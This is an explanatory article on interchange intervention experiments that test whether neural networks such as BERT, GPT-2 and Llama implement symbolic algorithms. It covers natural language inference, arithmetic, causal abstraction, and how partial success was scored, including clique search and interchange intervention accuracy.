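# Early interchange intervention studies of natural language inference, arithmetic and equality networks

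## What does it mean to ask whether a network runs an algorithm?

Interchange intervention studies test whether a trained neural network reaches its answers by the steps of a particular symbolic algorithm, such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third". A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations on lists of numbers, and training sets the constants in that chain. Anyone who has the constants can print every intermediate number, but people ask questions about the network in words, and the printout doesn't answer them. A post from the Stanford AI Lab calls this "something of a paradox".

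From 2020 onward, a group centred at Stanford University tried to test by experiment whether a network runs a given algorithm. They copied internal states from a network's run on one input into its run on another, then compared the resulting output with what the algorithm would produce after the same exchange. They tested networks that label pairs of sentences, a small illustrative network that adds three numbers, and networks that determine whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects are the same within both pairs or different within both.

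### Entailment between sentences and between words

The sentence-pair networks perform natural language inference, which means they take a premise and a hypothesis and output a label for the relation between them. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, a set of 570,152 such pairs collected mostly by showing crowd workers the caption of a photograph and asking for three new captions. For example, if the original caption is "Two dogs are running through a field", then "There are animals outdoors" is definitely true of the same photo, so the label is *entailment*. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, so the label is *neutral*. "The pets are sitting on a couch" must be false, so the label is *contradiction*.

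These labels record ordinary judgement, and some depend on a convention. "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" only if both sentences describe the same sinking. When four more people labelled each of about 57,000 pairs, all five labels matched for 58%. The Stanford experiments use a narrower range of examples, where a rule determines the label and an exact algorithm can get every case right.

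The simplest such rule starts from single words. "Dance" entails "move", because whatever dances moves. The relation carries over to whole sentences, so "The children are dancing" entails "The children are moving". Negation reverses the direction. "The children are not moving" entails "The children are not dancing", but children who are not dancing may or may not be moving. Linguists call this behaviour *monotonicity*. In a plain sentence, replacing a specific word with a more general one keeps the sentence true (upward monotone). Under "not", replacing a general word with a more specific one keeps it true (downward monotone).

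In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) write the rule as a short algorithm called INFER. It takes two sentences that differ in one word and finds the relation between the two differing words. It reverses that relation if the sentences contain "not" and otherwise leaves the relation unchanged. The result determines the label, which is always entailment or neutral for these pairs. The important part is the word relation, an intermediate value that the algorithm computes and then uses.

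### Same answers, different steps

A lookup table could return the same labels as INFER without computing a word relation or reversing anything. It would list every pair of words twice, once with "not" and once without, and give a label for each entry. Nobody could distinguish the table from INFER by their answers on the listed pairs.

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the function a system computes from the procedure and representations it uses to compute it, and both from the hardware it runs on. Whether a network runs INFER is a question about procedure, which Marr placed at the algorithmic level, and Geiger and colleagues pose it in those terms.

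Testing a network on new inputs will expose a crude lookup table, but it is less help in distinguishing two real algorithms that give the same output for every input. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, studied such a case in networks that read bracketed sums from left to right. To compute 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), a recursive strategy works out the innermost bracket first, so on reaching the 3 it holds −1, with the 5 set aside for later. A cumulative strategy keeps a running total and flips signs as the brackets require, so at the same point it holds 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. Both strategies end with −1, so finding out which one a network uses requires examining the intermediate values inside it.

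### BERT as a grid of vectors

Most of the sentence experiments look inside BERT, a language model built at Google and introduced in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). BERT splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a new vector for every token at every layer. The smaller of its two main versions has 12 layers, and each vector holds 768 numbers. A sentence pair of 20 tokens therefore produces 240 vectors, in a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each token.

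Each vector depends on the whole row below it, including positions to its left and right. The vector above "dancing" in row 5 can therefore carry information about "not", about the other sentence, or about something people have no name for. There are also columns for separator tokens, which mark where each sentence ends, and for a dummy token called CLS (short for "classification"), which stands at the front.

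Devlin and colleagues first trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, mainly to fill in masked words. To adapt it to inference, a developer adds a small layer that turns the top CLS vector into a score for each label, then continues training all the weights on labelled pairs. The added layer's only input is the top CLS vector, so whatever BERT computes elsewhere in the grid can affect the label only through that vector.

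If BERT runs INFER, some *location* in this grid, such as the vector above one token at one layer, should hold the word relation.

### Why finding the information is not enough

The obvious way to look for it is with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information out of a network's internal state. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general method. Researchers freeze the network, run it on many inputs x, and record the vector f_l(x) that it produces at layer l. They then train the probe, g, to predict some property z of the input from that vector alone. If g does well on inputs it was not trained on, the vector carries information about z.

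Hupkes and colleagues had already used probes to look for the variables of an algorithm. Their best recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and keeps 15 numbers as its memory, was good at bracketed sums. They trained linear probes to predict the value that the cumulative and recursive strategies would each hold after each symbol. Across 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the probes' predictions correlated with the true values at 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. They concluded that the network roughly follows the cumulative strategy, though the match was poor for expressions whose brackets nest to the right.

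Such results may reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network represents. Belinkov describes a check that John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019. They train the same probe on random labels, which it can learn only by memorising, and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. They call the difference *selectivity*. This check guards against an over-powerful probe, but it doesn't address the deeper problem that a network can contain information and never use it.

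*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a tiny network that takes three numbers and has three hidden units. The first unit computes the sum of the first two numbers, the second computes the sum of all three, and the third copies the third number. The output gives the second unit weight 1 and the other two weight 0. On the input (2, 5, 1), the units hold 7, 8 and 1, and the output is 8. Replacing the 7 with 1,000 leaves the output at 8, because the first unit has weight 0. Yet a probe on that unit recovers the sum of the first two numbers perfectly on every input, which could wrongly suggest that the network adds those two numbers and then adds the third.

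For example, BERT's classifier takes only the CLS vector from the top row, so the other top-row vectors cannot affect the label, however much information a probe extracts from them.

Trained networks also encode information that does not help with their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, filtered a large inference dataset to keep only the pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense, leaving 69,652 for training. Because tense never varies in these pairs, it cannot help distinguish the labels. They trained several inference networks on the pairs and then probed them for tense. For one network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the same design trained on an equally large ordinary sample and 50% for guessing.

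Much of that information came from outside the task. The networks started from ready-made word vectors, and when Ravichander and colleagues trained on the full collection from random word vectors instead, tense accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%. They did not test BERT-style networks, but BERT is trained on billions of words before it learns the inference task, so it very likely contains unused information too.

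Probes can still be useful. Belinkov reports one experiment in which researchers used a probe for the grammatical number of the subject to adjust a language model's states. The model's verb agreement improved, so it evidently used the information the probe had found. In another experiment, removing properties that probes could easily read did not always harm the model's predictions much. A probe's success therefore doesn't establish whether the model uses the information. For this reason, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 review of research on the internal workings of networks, recommends probes only for generating hypotheses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns that a network may carry "leftover" information that later steps never use.

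### Changing a state and watching the output

To find out whether a network uses a state, one has to change that state. Predicting what should happen next requires the algorithm in a form that can be changed in the same way. This form is called a *causal model*, a set of variables that each have a rule for computing their value from other variables. INFER becomes a causal model with variables for the word relation, the presence of "not", and the label. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its rule, and the variables that depend on it change accordingly. For example, forcing INFER's word relation to its opposite reverses the label.

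Icard's *From Programs to Causal Models* (2017) works out how to treat programs in general this way, by holding a variable fixed while the program runs. In one example, Alf is in trouble, and his neighbours Bea and Cam each look once to see whether the other is already on the way, and set off if not. If "Alf is in trouble" is set to true, both go, since neither sees the other leaving. If "Bea is going" is also set to true from the start, Cam stays at home. Bea goes in both runs, but what Cam does depends on when her going becomes true. A record of how things normally turn out would not show this dependence, which is the kind of fact that distinguishes a procedure from a table of its results.

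The *high-level model* is the algorithm that the researchers suppose the network implements, written as a causal model. Here it is INFER. An *alignment* is a hypothesis that pairs each variable in the high-level model with a location in the network. For example, it might pair the word relation with the row-5 vector above the changed word in the hypothesis sentence.

An *interchange intervention* runs the network on one input, the *base*, while replacing one internal state with the state it had on another input, the *source*. For example, the base could be "The children are dancing" followed by "The children are moving", which is an entailment. The source could be "A dog is asleep" followed by "A poodle is asleep", which is neutral because the sleeping dog may be a terrier. The intervention then replaces the row-5 vector above "moving" with the row-5 vector above "poodle".

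In this swap, the base's word relation runs from specific to general, and the source's runs from general to specific. With no "not" present, putting the source's relation into the base must change INFER's label from entailment to neutral. If BERT keeps the word relation at that location and uses it, BERT's output should change in the same way, even though the input is still about children. If the source had been "A poodle is asleep" followed by "A dog is asleep", the two relations would match and the label should not change. A location that does nothing would pass that test every time, so the swaps that should change the label provide most of the evidence. Because there are only two labels, a single correct result could easily be chance, so the experiments need a great many pairs.

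Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used the same operation in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* to trace gender bias in language models. In their worked example, a model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 22.4% of the time and "he" 3.1%, a he-to-she ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to about 13. They then left "nurse" in the sentence, set a single neuron to the value it takes when the word is "man", and measured how far the ratio moved. This gives the share of the effect that passes through that neuron. It doesn't test whether the model runs a particular algorithm, because no algorithm had predicted what the ratio should be. The Stanford studies use an algorithm to predict the result of every swap.

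Researchers can also disturb a state by setting a vector to zero or adding noise to it, as the Stanford AI Lab post mentions. A swapped vector at least comes from a real input, though the resulting mixture of base and source may be one that no real sentence would produce.

### The studies in order

- **2020.** Geiger and colleagues test BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, with and without negation.
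- **2021.** Geiger and colleagues explain the method on a network that adds three numbers, connect it to a formal theory of causal abstraction, and apply it to sentences with several quantifiers such as "every" and "no".
- **2022.** Geiger, Wu and colleagues, in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, use interchange interventions during training, to push a network towards a chosen high-level model.
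- **2023.** *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) re-examines equality and word entailment with a method that learns the alignment instead of trying candidates one by one.

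## How does the test work on a network that adds three numbers?

Geiger and colleagues (2021) explain the test using addition, where anyone can check the predictions by hand. The network takes three whole numbers x, y and z, each from 0 to 9, and outputs their sum. The high-level model computes S1 = x + y, copies z into a variable W, and outputs S1 + W.

Geiger and colleagues chose this network's weights by hand so that it would run the algorithm. The example therefore demonstrates the method and isn't a discovery about a trained network. Researchers later ran similar tests on networks that had learned to add, and the results were messier.

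### Predicting the result of a swap

For the base input (1, 2, 3), the algorithm computes S1 = 3 and outputs 6. For the source input (4, 5, 6), it computes S1 = 9 and outputs 15. If the source's S1 replaces the base's, the algorithm outputs 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

The hypothesis is that some location in the network, L1, stores x + y. To test it, a researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the state at L1 with its state from the run on (4, 5, 6). The network should then output 12, which isn't the right answer to either input.

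One success like this proves little, because each source number is 3 more than the base number in the same place, so replacing any two of the three numbers gives 12. For example, if L1 stored y + z instead, the swap would give 1 + 5 + 6 = 12. The Stanford AI Lab post uses the base (1, 3, 5) with the same source, which is a better choice because the results differ. Replacing x + y gives 14, y + z gives 12, and x + z gives 13.

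The hypothesis therefore has to hold for every base a = (x, y, z) and every source a′ = (x′, y′, z′):

C[S1 ← a′](a) = N[L1 ← a′](a)

The left side is the algorithm's output on the base when S1 has its value from the source. This output is always x′ + y′ + z. The right side is the network's output on the base when L1 has its state from the source. A second equation of the same form tests whether another location, L2, corresponds to W. The predicted output in that test is x + y + z′.

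The 1,000 possible inputs form a million ordered pairs. A location with no effect on the output would pass only on the 6.7% of pairs where x + y equals x′ + y′. Passing by luck is also much less likely than with two labels.

L1 may also contain information about z, as long as that information doesn't affect the output. The sources (4, 5, 6) and (4, 5, 0) may produce different states at L1, but with the base (1, 2, 3) both must give 12.

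### Constructive abstraction

If both equations hold for all pairs, Geiger and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is a *constructive abstraction* of the network. This means that the network's parts can be sorted into groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, so that changing a group has the same consequences as changing its variable. The network can have far more parts and connections than the algorithm. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined constructive abstraction in 2019, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes it as "perhaps the paradigmatic" notion of causal abstraction.

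Geiger, Potts and Icard (2023), in *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation*, give a compact definition. It starts from an alignment with two parts:

- A partition puts every variable of the network into exactly one cell. Each variable of the algorithm has its own non-empty cell, and one further cell, which may be empty, holds whatever the algorithm leaves out.
- For each of the algorithm's variables, a map translates states of its cell into values of the variable. Every value must have at least one state that translates into it, but some states may have no translation.

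Together, these maps form a translation, τ, from states of the network to states of the algorithm. It also translates interventions. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that has a translation,

τ(N under i) = C under τ(i)

Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the change and then running the algorithm. For example, if the adder's inputs are fixed at 1, 2 and 3 and L1 is fixed at 9, the network outputs 12. Translating that change means fixing x, y and z at 1, 2 and 3 and S1 at 9, and the algorithm then also outputs 12. The intermediate variables must match too, so W must be 3 in both cases.

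The definition places no condition on interventions that have no translation. For example, S1 can only be a whole number from 0 to 18, so setting L1 to 2.5 has no counterpart in the algorithm, and the network may then produce any output.

In a trained network, nobody knows in advance how to translate the state at L1. Interchange interventions avoid this problem because every state they insert comes from a known input. For example, a state from the input (4, 5, 6) has to translate to S1 = 9. The full definition also covers interventions that set S1 from one source and W from another. The 2023 paper extends interchange interventions to high-level models with several intermediate variables.

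### One sum, stored twice

The hand-built network receives three numbers, x, y and z, each as a list of ten entries with a 1 in the place for that number and 0 everywhere else. It has three hidden units. The weights into H1 and H3 convert the first two lists back into numbers and add them, so H1 = H3 = x + y. The weights into H2 recover the third number, giving H2 = z. The output weights for H1, H2 and H3 are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is H1 + H2 and H3 has no effect.

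| Run | H1 | H2 | H3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Source (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Base with H1 from the source | 9 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| Base with H2 from the source | 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Base with H3 from the source | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

H1 therefore stores S1, H2 stores W, and H3 belongs in the cell for leftover units. The appendix instead places S1 in H3 and W in H1. This contradicts the output weights it gives, though later steps of its proof treat H3 as the leftover unit.

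A probe reads x + y perfectly from both H1 and H3. The two units hold the same number on every input, so no probe or control task can distinguish them from recorded states alone. Unlike the earlier three-unit network, this one does add x and y first, but a probe still can't identify the unit the output depends on. One swap at each unit is enough to identify it.

### A network that learned to add

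Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI, on prompts of the form "X+Y+Z=", with each number between 1 and 10. The model learned to solve the task perfectly, and they then tested how it computed the sum.

The researchers compared seven high-level models, each with a single intermediate variable P. In three of them, P is one of the inputs (X, Y or Z), so no addition has happened yet. In three more, P is the sum of two inputs (X + Y, Y + Z or X + Z). In the last, P is the sum of all three, and the output is P.

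For each model and layer, *distributed alignment search* (DAS) used gradient descent to learn a rotation of the network's state under which a variable occupies its own dimensions. In the main results, P could take up 256 dimensions, spread across the vectors above all the tokens in the prompt. The score was *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the high-level model's.

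Up to layer 4, DAS could find X, Y and Z separately with high accuracy. By layer 11, it could find only the total. Between those layers, it found each partial sum with only partial accuracy, and there was no layer where the network had clearly finished X + Y but not started to add Z. DAS found X + Y more accurately than the other two partial sums, probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right and has access to X but not Z when it processes Y.

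The model in which P is the total scored perfectly at every layer, but this doesn't mean that the network adds early. The model predicts that every swap will produce the source's answer, and replacing everything at a layer that affects the output would do that in any network that adds correctly. Pîslar and colleagues call this model trivial because it doesn't specify any intermediate steps.

### Different algorithms for different inputs

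An IIA of 70%, for example, is hard to interpret. The network might store X + Y on most inputs and do something else on the rest, or X + Y might be a misleading description throughout. Geiger's earlier studies looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeds. Pîslar and colleagues considered this too rigid, since a single failed swap rules out a set.

Instead, they let different inputs have different high-level models. As an illustration, they describe a network that adds X + Y first when X is at most 3, adds Y + Z first when X is between 4 and 6, and adds all three numbers at once when X is larger. In the actual analysis, a search procedure chooses the groups of inputs:

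1. For each candidate model, it tests swaps between all pairs of inputs, in both directions.
2. It ranks the inputs by how well their swaps succeed, and adds them to a group in that order for as long as the group's IIA stays above a chosen threshold.
3. It assigns the largest group to its model, removes those inputs, and repeats the process with the rest.

Any leftover inputs go to the trivial model. Pîslar and colleagues define the *strength* of the hypothesis as the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model, and they measure its *faithfulness* by IIA. There is a trade-off between the two. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect faithfulness but zero strength, while assigning every input to X + Y gives full strength but lower faithfulness, because many swaps contradict the hypothesis.

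They applied this to layer 7 of the adding network. At thresholds between 0.9 and 1, the combined models covered more inputs than their components alone. At 0.8, the advantage disappeared. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate short logical expressions, a task with only 64 possible inputs. When they required every swap to succeed, the single models in two comparisons covered at most half of the inputs, while the combinations covered 75% and 88%. At a threshold of 0.8, every model covered all the inputs.

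Some of this gain is automatic, because the procedure begins with the largest group that any single model can cover, so adding more models can't reduce the total. It also selects inputs because their swaps succeeded, then scores the hypothesis on those same swaps. A rule such as "X is at most 3" would be more convincing, because it would predict which model applies to inputs outside the search. Pîslar and colleagues don't report such a rule for the adding network. Covered inputs also don't have to involve a partial sum, because models in which P is only X, Y or Z count towards strength too.

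### Do larger language models store partial sums?

A language model that answers "A+B+C=" in one step could add A and B at the token B, store the result there, and add C later. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Meta's Llama-3-8B needs to do this. The numbers went up to 100, and the full model answered 99.4% of the sums correctly.

For the first 15 layers, the researchers replaced the vector above each token with an average over prompts that had the same token in that place but different numbers elsewhere. The vector above B therefore contained nothing about the value of A. In the next two layers, they let the last token read from the other tokens, which could not read from one another. After that, the last token could no longer read from the others. This restricted model correctly answered 99.5% of the sums that the full model had got right.

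So Llama-3-8B does not need to store A + B at the token B. Mamidanna and colleagues also found three attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, that each focus on a different one of the three numbers. This suggests that the numbers reach the last token separately. The model may still add A and B there before adding C, and without the restrictions, it may also do some redundant adding at B. The restricted model failed almost completely on word problems and Python code, even with only two numbers to add.

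Other evidence seems to favour stored intermediate results. In *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.2-3B expressions that mix operations, such as 2 + 3 × 3. They used the model's output layer to convert its intermediate states into scores for possible next tokens. For 63.6% of the 4,401 prompts that the model answered correctly, the intermediate result (here 9) had the top score at some layer. But like a probe, this readout doesn't establish that the model used the 9 to reach 11. The expressions also didn't include plain sums of three numbers.

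*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) describes a further problem with reading out a partial sum, for problems of the form a + b − c. The partial sum a + b equals the answer plus c. If a state contains both the answer and c, a probe may recover a + b even though the network never computed it as a step.

Merin tested such problems on Ouro-1.4B, a language model that runs its layers up to four times. Merin could read a + b from the model's state just before the last digit of the answer. Replacing the part of the state that held the answer with the same part from another problem changed the digit to that problem's digit in 90% of pairs. Replacing the part that held a + b did so in only 1.7%. Making the swap earlier raised this to about 4%, compared with 0.3% for a random part of the state. Merin leaves open whether the model uses a + b there.

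The result was clearer for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Each problem defined a number b as the sum or difference of two digits, then asked for a third digit plus or minus b. Merin paired problems that had the same answer but different values of b. At every layer, Merin replaced one problem's whole state with the other's at all five tokens between the equation for b and the position just before the answer. If those tokens carried b, the model should have given a new answer that was wrong for both problems. It did so in 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, compared with 88% to 90% when Merin replaced the state at one of the original digits. Those tokens evidently didn't carry b as a separate value. In pairs with different answers, 8% of swaps produced the answer to the problem that supplied the state, so the tokens may carry a weak trace of the answer, or of b combined with the third digit.

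Smaller networks do learn to store intermediate results under some training conditions. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on chains such as "a=4+6, d=a+5, c=1+d", using arithmetic that wraps around to 0 after 22. When the steps always came in order, the network solved every test problem of up to five steps, the most in its training data, and 99% of those with six.

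They then swapped in states from problems with different numbers in the first two steps. At locations after the network had computed d, these swaps had little effect when d kept its value of 15, as in "a=4+1, d=a+10", and a much larger effect when the new numbers changed d. This is good evidence that the later steps depend on d and not on the numbers used to compute it. This test is weaker than the one on the hand-built adder, though, because Lin and colleagues measured how far the score of the correct answer fell, not whether the network output the number that the algorithm predicts.

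A network trained with the steps in shuffled order learned to combine the numbers directly instead of working step by step. This works for addition because the order doesn't matter, but it fails when a problem subtracts a variable.

Merin also trained five small networks on a task where the order of the steps matters. The networks had to combine two numbers, look up the result in a fixed, scrambled table, and add a third number. In all five, swapping the part of the state that held the first result produced the predicted answer 60 to 98 percentage points more often than swapping a random part. In plain addition, a network can add the three numbers in any order or all at once. That may be why X + Y was so hard to isolate in GPT-2 small, even though it got every sum right.

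## How were the locations of variables found, and how was partial success scored?

Whoever chose the hand-built adder's weights knew in advance that H1 held x + y, but nobody knows in advance what each location in a fine-tuned BERT holds. A researcher who suspects that it stores the relation between two words has to guess where, test the guess with swaps, and decide how to interpret a guess that works for only some inputs. The Stanford group first used *brute-force search*, trying candidate locations one after another and keeping the best. By 2023 its members had replaced both the search and the scoring method.

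### Thirty-six candidates

The 2020 experiments used Monotonicity NLI (MoNLI), a set of 2,678 sentence pairs, 1,202 of which contain "not". The two sentences in each pair differ in one word. Testing one location on every ordered pair of inputs takes 2,678 × 2,678 swaps, or about 7 million. A sentence pair of 20 tokens has 240 vectors in BERT's grid, so testing every location would take about 1.7 billion swaps.

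Geiger and colleagues limited the candidate locations to three columns: the one above the changed word in the premise, the one above its replacement in the hypothesis, and the one above CLS. Each column had 12 rows, which left 36 candidates. Probes could rule out few of these, because they predicted the word relation accurately at 34 of the 36.

Testing even 36 locations in full would have taken almost 300 million swaps, more than the researchers could run. Instead, they ran a random sample of swaps at each location and picked the one where the successes clustered most, which was the row-3 vector above the changed word in the hypothesis. They ran all 7 million swaps only at that location. The paper doesn't give the size of the samples or the measure of clustering, so it's unclear how close the second-best location came.

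The search also assumed that BERT stores the relation in the same location for every input. If BERT used one location for sentences with "not" and another for the rest, the search would find only part of the mechanism. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge this and also point out that a whole vector may be too coarse a unit, since the relation might occupy only some of its 768 numbers.

### A week of swaps

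The 2021 study had more variables to find, 14 in all. Its dataset, Multiply Quantified NLI (MQNLI), consists of template sentences such as "every silly professor sells not every book". The high-level model computes the relation between matching words in the premise and hypothesis, then between matching phrases, and finally between the sentences. Geiger and colleagues searched for each of its 14 intermediate variables in 11 of BERT's 12 rows, leaving out the top row because only its CLS vector affects the output. The 154 runs averaged 1.15 hours each, or a little over a week of computing.

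The researchers chose the columns by hand. For the relation between the two object nouns, they looked above those nouns. For the relation between the two object noun phrases, they looked above both nouns and both adjectives. They also tried CLS and the separator tokens for every variable. The swaps used a sample of 1,000 inputs that BERT had labelled correctly, which gives a million ordered pairs at each location.

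The researchers chose the columns by hand, so a failure to find a variable is evidence only about the locations they tried. If BERT stored the relation between the object nouns in the column above the verb, for example, this search would have missed it.

### Cliques

An exact abstraction requires every swap to succeed. In both studies, the researchers expected a trained network to fall short of this, so they looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeds.

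Suppose there are six inputs, A to F. In A, B, C and D, the word relation runs from specific to general, as from "dancing" to "moving", and in E and F it runs from general to specific. The table gives invented results for one location. A tick means that BERT's output after the swap matches INFER's.

| Base | Source A | Source B | Source C | Source D | Source E | Source F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
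| A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| C | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ |
| D | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| E | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| F | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |

These results can be shown as a graph, with a dot for each input and a line between two dots if the swap succeeds in both directions. The graph has nine lines: A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D, C–D, E–F, A–E and B–E. C and E have no line between them because C's output is right with E's state but E's output is wrong with C's. A *clique* is a set of dots that are all connected to each other, so the network behaves exactly as the algorithm predicts for swaps within a clique.

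The largest clique here is A, B, C and D. It is worthless as evidence, though, because those four inputs share the same relation and INFER predicts that no swap among them will change anything. Both studies therefore counted a clique only if it contained a swap that changes the output. The 2021 study calls a base e and a source e′ *impactful* if the high-level model predicts such a change:

C[V ← e′](e) ≠ C(e)

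Here V is the variable under test. With this rule, the best clique in the example is A, B and E, and the score is 3 out of 6.

For a graph with thousands of dots, no known method is sure to find the largest clique in a reasonable time. The 2020 study used a greedy algorithm, which takes the best-looking step each time and never goes back:

1. Delete the input with the fewest output-changing lines, and repeat until every remaining input has at least α of them.
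2. Delete the input with the fewest lines of any kind, and repeat until only a clique remains.

(The appendix words the first stopping rule as "less than α", which would end the deletions before they had removed the poorly connected inputs.)

In the example, C, D and F have no output-changing lines. With α = 1, the algorithm deletes those three, leaving A, B and E, which form a clique. With α = 2, it deletes every input, because only E has two output-changing lines and it loses one when A or B is deleted. Geiger and colleagues tried values of α from 1 to 10 and kept the best result. The algorithm may miss a larger clique, so the reported size is a lower bound.

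### How large a clique would luck produce?

The largest clique in the 2020 study had 98 inputs. For comparison, Geiger and colleagues considered a graph of 2,678 dots in which a coin toss decides whether any two have a line between them. With n dots, the expected number of cliques of size k is

(n choose k) × 2^−(k choose 2)

The first factor is the number of possible sets of k dots, and the second is the chance that every pair in a set is joined by a line. The paper omits the minus sign from the exponent, which would give 10^115 cliques of size 21. There are about 10^52 sets of 21 inputs, each with 210 pairs, so with the sign restored the expected number of cliques is about 10^−11. The paper's bound of 10^−8 for cliques of more than 20 inputs is therefore correct. By the same formula, the largest clique in such a random graph would usually have 17 or 18 inputs.

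The coin toss slightly overestimates the size of cliques expected by chance, because a line requires both swaps to succeed. If each swap gave a random output, only a quarter of the pairs would have lines.

A clique of 98 is thus far larger than random outputs would produce. But random outputs are a weak comparison, because a swap at an irrelevant location leaves BERT's answer unchanged rather than randomizing it. MoNLI is balanced, with 1,339 inputs for each of the two word relations. If BERT labels them all correctly, a location with no effect on the output produces two cliques of 1,339 inputs, each more than 13 times the size of the one Geiger and colleagues found. The rule excludes both because neither contains a swap that changes the output.

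### What one output-changing swap rules out

In MoNLI, this rule is stricter than it sounds because the word relation has only two values. If a clique contains at least one input with each value, every swap between inputs with different values must reverse the output. A clique of 98 inputs has 4,753 pairs, and at least 97 of them must change the output in both directions. In the minimum case, 97 inputs share one relation and one input has the other, so swaps in the remaining 98% of pairs should leave the output unchanged.

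MQNLI gives no such guarantee. Its relations can take more than two values, and the label often doesn't depend on the relation being tested. For example, suppose that all but one of the inputs in a clique of several hundred have the same value, and only one input's label would change if it received the exception's value. The clique could then contain a single swap that should change the output, and a location that did almost nothing could produce such a clique. Geiger and colleagues (2021) partly guard against this by also reporting how often the swaps that should change the output succeed at each location.

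Using only correctly labelled inputs prevents another kind of false match. Suppose BERT wrongly labels an entailment pair as neutral, and the algorithm predicts that a certain swap will change entailment to neutral. A swap at a location with no effect would match this prediction, because BERT's output was already neutral. If BERT had labelled the pair correctly, its output would have to change to match the prediction. The 2020 study achieves much the same thing by counting a swap as output-changing only if BERT's own output changes.

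Neither version of the rule excludes a location that holds the finished answer, even if BERT doesn't store the word relation there. BERT's classifier uses only the top CLS vector, so swapping that vector always produces the source's label. INFER also predicts the source's label when both inputs contain "not", because it reverses the incoming relation just as it did for the source. The same is true when neither input contains "not". BERT labelled 90% of the held-out "not" pairs correctly, so more than 1,000 of the 1,202 should form a clique at the top CLS vector, with hundreds of thousands of output-changing swaps.

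That vector was one of the 36 candidates in 2020. By this reasoning it should have beaten the chosen location easily, and the paper doesn't explain why it didn't. To distinguish the word relation from the answer, a clique has to mix inputs with and without "not". When the base and source have the same word relation but only the source contains "not", the label should stay the same, whereas copying the source's answer would change it.

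### Reporting the best location

For each variable, the 2021 study reports the largest clique found at any of the dozens of locations tested, though an appendix covers the others. Taking the maximum favours locations that score well by chance. If each of 36 useless locations independently has a 5% chance of reaching some score, the chance that at least one reaches it is 84%.

This hardly matters against the coin-toss baseline, since 10^−11 multiplied by 36 is still tiny. It matters more for a location with a weak or patchy effect, where nobody has worked out what clique to expect. A simple remedy is to choose the location with one set of inputs and score it with another, but neither study describes doing this.

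As a useful control in the 2021 study, Geiger and colleagues ran the same search on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence one token at a time. Its best clique for any variable covered only 2.5% of the inputs, so picking the best of many locations doesn't automatically produce a large clique. But the LSTM had barely learned the task, with 46% accuracy on new examples compared with BERT's 88%. A better control would be a network that solves the task in a different way.

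### Counting swaps instead of cliques

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, used a simpler score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of all swaps that succeed, whether or not they form a clique. For n inputs, a variable V and a location L,

IIA = (1/n²) × the number of pairs (b, s) for which C[V ← s](b) = N[L ← s](b)

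where b is the base and s the source. When n² is too large, researchers estimate IIA from a random sample of pairs.

In the six-input example, 27 of the 36 swaps succeed, so IIA is 75%, while the best valid clique covers 50% of the inputs. But 20 of the 27 successes are swaps that should leave the output unchanged, including six in which an input receives its own state. Swaps at a location with no effect would also succeed in those 20 cases, giving an IIA of 56%. The other 7 successes are among the 16 swaps that should change the output.

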